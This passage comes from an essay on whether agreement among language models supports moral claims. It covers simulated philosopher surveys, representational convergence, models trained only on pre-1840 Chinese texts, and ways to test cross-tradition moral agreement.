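Answers were scored from 0 for rejecting a position to 1 for accepting it. The variance of the real philosophers' answers to a question averaged 0.062, while the models' variances ranged from 0.026 to 0.043, or 1.4 to 2.4 times lower. Shi and Haupt's project page gives a range of 1.8 to 3.6 times lower, so the size of the gap depends on the version of the analysis. The models also relied on stereotypes. In a larger survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason. In the models' answers, the difference averaged 69 points.

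These results show less about convergence than the title suggests. Shi and Haupt set the models to give their most probable answer every time. Suppose 70% of philosophers with a certain profile accept a view and 30% reject it. The best guess for each philosopher is that she accepts it, so a model that guesses as well as the profile allows will predict that all of them accept it. It will also exaggerate the connection between the profile and the view. Low variance and strong stereotypes are therefore partly a result of good guessing under these conditions. The models were also predicting other people's opinions, so their answers may differ from what they would say if asked for their own.

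The study is still a good reason not to replace real philosophers with simulated ones. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) found a similar pattern with simulated physicists and philosophers of science. Their average views were within about nine percentage points of the real averages, but the real people's views varied considerably more. A simulated panel may therefore reflect the majority view but leave out the dissenters, who are most likely to find what is wrong with a surprising claim.

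Giving several copies of one model different roles has a similar weakness. *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026) had three copies of a Qwen model solve 100 school mathematics problems in different roles. Their written reasoning had an average similarity of 0.888 out of 1, and the three explanations were equivalent to 2.17 distinct ones by a measure of how many different directions they took. Explanations can differ in content and still contain the same error, so the three copies may well count for less than 2.17 independent votes.

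### The Platonic representation hypothesis

A more hopeful explanation for why models resemble one another is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models improve, their internal representations of the reality behind their data converge. The name refers to Plato's theory that what we perceive is like a shadow of an ideal reality.

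Huh and colleagues tested whether pictures that a vision model places close together have captions that a language model also places close together. The overlap rose as language models improved, but it reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means complete overlap. Later studies cited by Kim and colleagues found that a program can translate one language model's embeddings into another's.

A photograph of a dog and a sentence about the dog are very different data, but they have a common cause, the dog. If two models that share no data arrive at the same structure, the dog is a good explanation. In ethics, the common cause of the training text is what people have said and felt about right and wrong, so models that converge on the structure behind this text would converge on a model of human moral opinion. That would reveal moral truth only if moral truth had shaped those opinions, as Huemer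 thinks it did. The debunkers' objection to convergence among societies therefore applies equally to convergence among models.

Reblitz-Richardson's study of moral directions comes closest to testing the hypothesis on moral concepts. The six directions for care, fairness and the other moral foundations had a similar arrangement in a small standard model, a larger standard model, and a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The average cosine between directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for matched non-moral concepts, so the moral concepts had something in common in all three models. But the same laboratory built the models with the same tokenizer and comparable training text, and Claude wrote most of the sentences used to find the directions. Similar text would produce similar arrangements whether or not there are moral facts.

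Models with identical moral concepts could still reach different verdicts, just as two historians can agree on what Kantians and utilitarians believe but disagree about which view is right. The hypothesis may well apply to how models organise moral ideas, but there is little reason yet to think it applies to which ideas they endorse, especially since post-training can change a model's verdicts while leaving most of its knowledge in place.

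### Models of separate traditions

Comparing pictures with text is useful because the two kinds of data are so different. The best moral equivalent would be two traditions that developed with little contact. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans suggested training some models only on Western texts and others only on Chinese ones. He also suggested training on both together, since no scholar in the year 500 could have read both literatures. A test of convergence needs the separate models, because if a Chinese and a Western model reached the same unexpected moral claim, shared web pages could not be the reason.

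The Chinese half now looks feasible. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model with 983 million parameters, trained from scratch on 12,262 Chinese books selected as pre-1840 works. Training took 21 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, so a small research group could afford to repeat it many times.

Dating the books was much harder than training the model. The collections Liu used give no publication dates, so he first assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This method placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The first model's training text effectively ended in 1644 but contained scattered twentieth-century material. For his second attempt, Liu used a modern language model to sort most of the books by title, category and opening characters, and software to delete paragraphs that mentioned later reigns or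 modern scholars. He then searched for signs of later writing that the software had not used, and found at least four books that appear to date from after 1840, as well as modern notes and prefaces.

Liu also measured the model's surprise at later events, relative to a modern model's. This relative surprise was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820, while other modern models showed almost no difference. It climbed gradually from a low point in the 1770s rather than jumping at 1840. Liu connects the early start with the court records in the training text, which mostly stop in 1820. When he added later court records to a smaller model's training text, its surprise at events from the 1820s onwards was lower than that of a similar model trained without those records. These results suggest that the cutoff roughly held, but a single missionary pamphlet containing a European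 moral idea could still be in the training text without showing up in these averages.

A cutoff of 1840 is too late for this purpose. The Jesuit Matteo Ricci published a collection of European sayings about friendship in Chinese in 1595, and Jesuits published a Latin translation of Confucius in Paris in 1687. Ideally, the training data for both models would stop around 1580. Liu has trained a smaller model on text up to 1644, and a tester could remove the Jesuit works and the Chinese replies to them from that text. Nobody seems to have built a European model to compare with it. The other documented models trained from scratch that Liu knows of are in English, with cutoffs between 1875 and 1946, when Confucius was already available in English translation. A European model with a 1580 cutoff would have to learn mainly from Latin, along with several languages that had no fixed spelling.

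Both models would also be weak. Lüshi-1840 is about a thirteenth the size of talkie-1930 and was trained on roughly a two-hundredth as much text. When Liu prompted it with "The fire-wheel carriage is", using an old term for a train, it generated text saying that the carriage got its name because it has the force of fire. This is a reasonable guess from the characters, but it is much simpler than an argument about what people owe their neighbours.

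### How a test might work

With models this weak, a tester could start by comparing the probabilities of different endings to a short story. Suppose a man has drawn water for his blind neighbour every morning for three years without promising to, and one day he stays at home without telling the neighbour. The possible endings are that he was free to stop and did no wrong, that he did wrong by stopping at all, or that he did wrong only by not telling the neighbour. The stories should avoid moral terms, because a translator choosing between "justice" and the Chinese *yi*, which covers both rightness and duty, adds an interpretation.

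Two models choosing among three endings will often agree by luck. If one prefers the third ending in 40% of stories and the other in 30%, they will both choose it in 12% even if their choices are unrelated. The tester needs many stories and should count only agreement above the level expected by chance. The stories should also include matters of pure convention. Mourners traditionally wore white in China and mostly black in Europe, so if both models preferred the same colour, the tester should suspect a leak or a fault in the scoring.

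Training each model several times on the same text, from different random starting points, would help. Training Lüshi-1840 ten times would take about nine days on one chip. A preference that appears in only two of the ten runs is probably an accident of training, and the tester should leave it out of any comparison.

Stronger models could explain their verdicts, and their reasons might differ. A Chinese model might fault the man for lacking *xin*, the virtue of being true to one's word, while a European one might cite Christian charity. If two sets of premises lead to the same specific verdict, an error in either set can't fully explain the agreement. But the tester would then have evidence only for the verdict, not for the principle about reliance that the modern model offered.

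### What separate traditions still share

China and Europe were never completely separate. The Buddhist and Daoist canons make up roughly a seventh of the text Liu selected, and many of the Buddhist works are translations from Indian languages. India had contact with the Greeks, and in the third century BC the emperor Ashoka had moral edicts carved in Greek at Kandahar. A tester could leave out the translated Buddhist works, but could not remove the centuries of Chinese thought that responded to them.

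Human psychology is a larger common cause. The Confucian philosopher Mencius wrote in the fourth century BC that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and pity. European readers recognise this reaction, probably because people everywhere inherit similar feelings towards children. Because both traditions record these feelings, models trained separately on each might agree that one must save the child. Debunkers would say that evolution gave us the feelings because they helped our ancestors raise children, and that it would have done so whether or not there was a moral fact behind them.

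Chinese and European societies also had similar problems and similar authors. Both were farming societies with powerful rulers, and educated men wrote most of what survives. Courts in both places could legally torture suspects to obtain confessions. Most writers in both assumed that a wife should obey her husband. Models trained on the two traditions would probably agree on both points even though they shared no training texts, and most people today would say both models were wrong.

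To measure how strongly agreement between two models supports a moral claim, a tester could list 100 claims that people now accept after long debate and 100 that they now reject, then count how many of each both models endorse. If both endorse 60 of the accepted claims and 40 of the rejected ones, their joint endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is right by only 1.5. This calculation uses present moral opinion as the answer key, and that opinion may be wrong. It would still show whether the two models agree on old prejudices as often as they agree on accepted claims.

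### Why agreement makes an idea less likely to be new

Confucius told a disciple not to do to others what he would not want done to himself, and the Book of Tobit, a Jewish text from before Christ, contains almost the same advice. Models trained separately on the two traditions would very probably agree on this rule. Their agreement would be some evidence that the rule is right, since it suited such different societies, but not that the models discovered anything, because the rule is in both training sets.

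Models tend to agree most on beliefs that people have stated often, because more training sets contain those beliefs and each model learns them more firmly. This is probably also why so many models compare time to a river. When ten ordinary models all advise an unreliable person against offering the first lift, a tester should therefore become more confident that the advice was somewhere in their training data. Models would have to work out an absent idea afresh each time, so it would probably appear in only a few answers.

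A tester should search for precursors of the claim before asking other models. If a thorough search and a trial with filtered training data show that the claim was probably absent, the models' agreement is less likely to come from common sources and so counts for more. If the tester asks other models first, their agreement may make the claim look so well established that nobody searches for precursors.

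### When models disagree

Disagreement between models doesn't show that a claim is wrong. A model may reject the claim about the first lift because it can't follow the argument, which the tester can check by asking it to restate the argument. Or its developers may have trained it never to discourage kindness, which the tester can check by putting the claim to a version without that training. A model that doesn't produce a claim unprompted hasn't rejected it either, so the tester should show each model the claims that the others produced.

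If two models trained on the same text from different random starting points give opposite verdicts, then the text and the training method do not determine the verdict. At most one of the verdicts can be right, and the model that gave it reached it partly by chance. This result is easy to obtain, and it undermines the claim that the model is a reliable source even if its answer is correct.

Disagreement between ordinary commercial models deserves more attention than their agreement. These models share so much training text, and are tuned so similarly, that we should expect them to agree. When they disagree, the shared material has probably left the question open, so a claim they disagree on may be a better place to look for a new moral idea than one they agree on.

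If the Chinese and European models disagreed about the man who drew water, the tester could add the facts that each tradition took for granted, such as whether neighbours had a legal duty to help one another. If the disagreement then disappeared, it was about circumstances. If it persisted, the traditions might weigh trust and freedom differently in a way that no further reasoning would resolve, as a value pluralist would expect. But the two small models might also have reasoned badly, and that will usually be the more likely explanation until much stronger models exist for both traditions.
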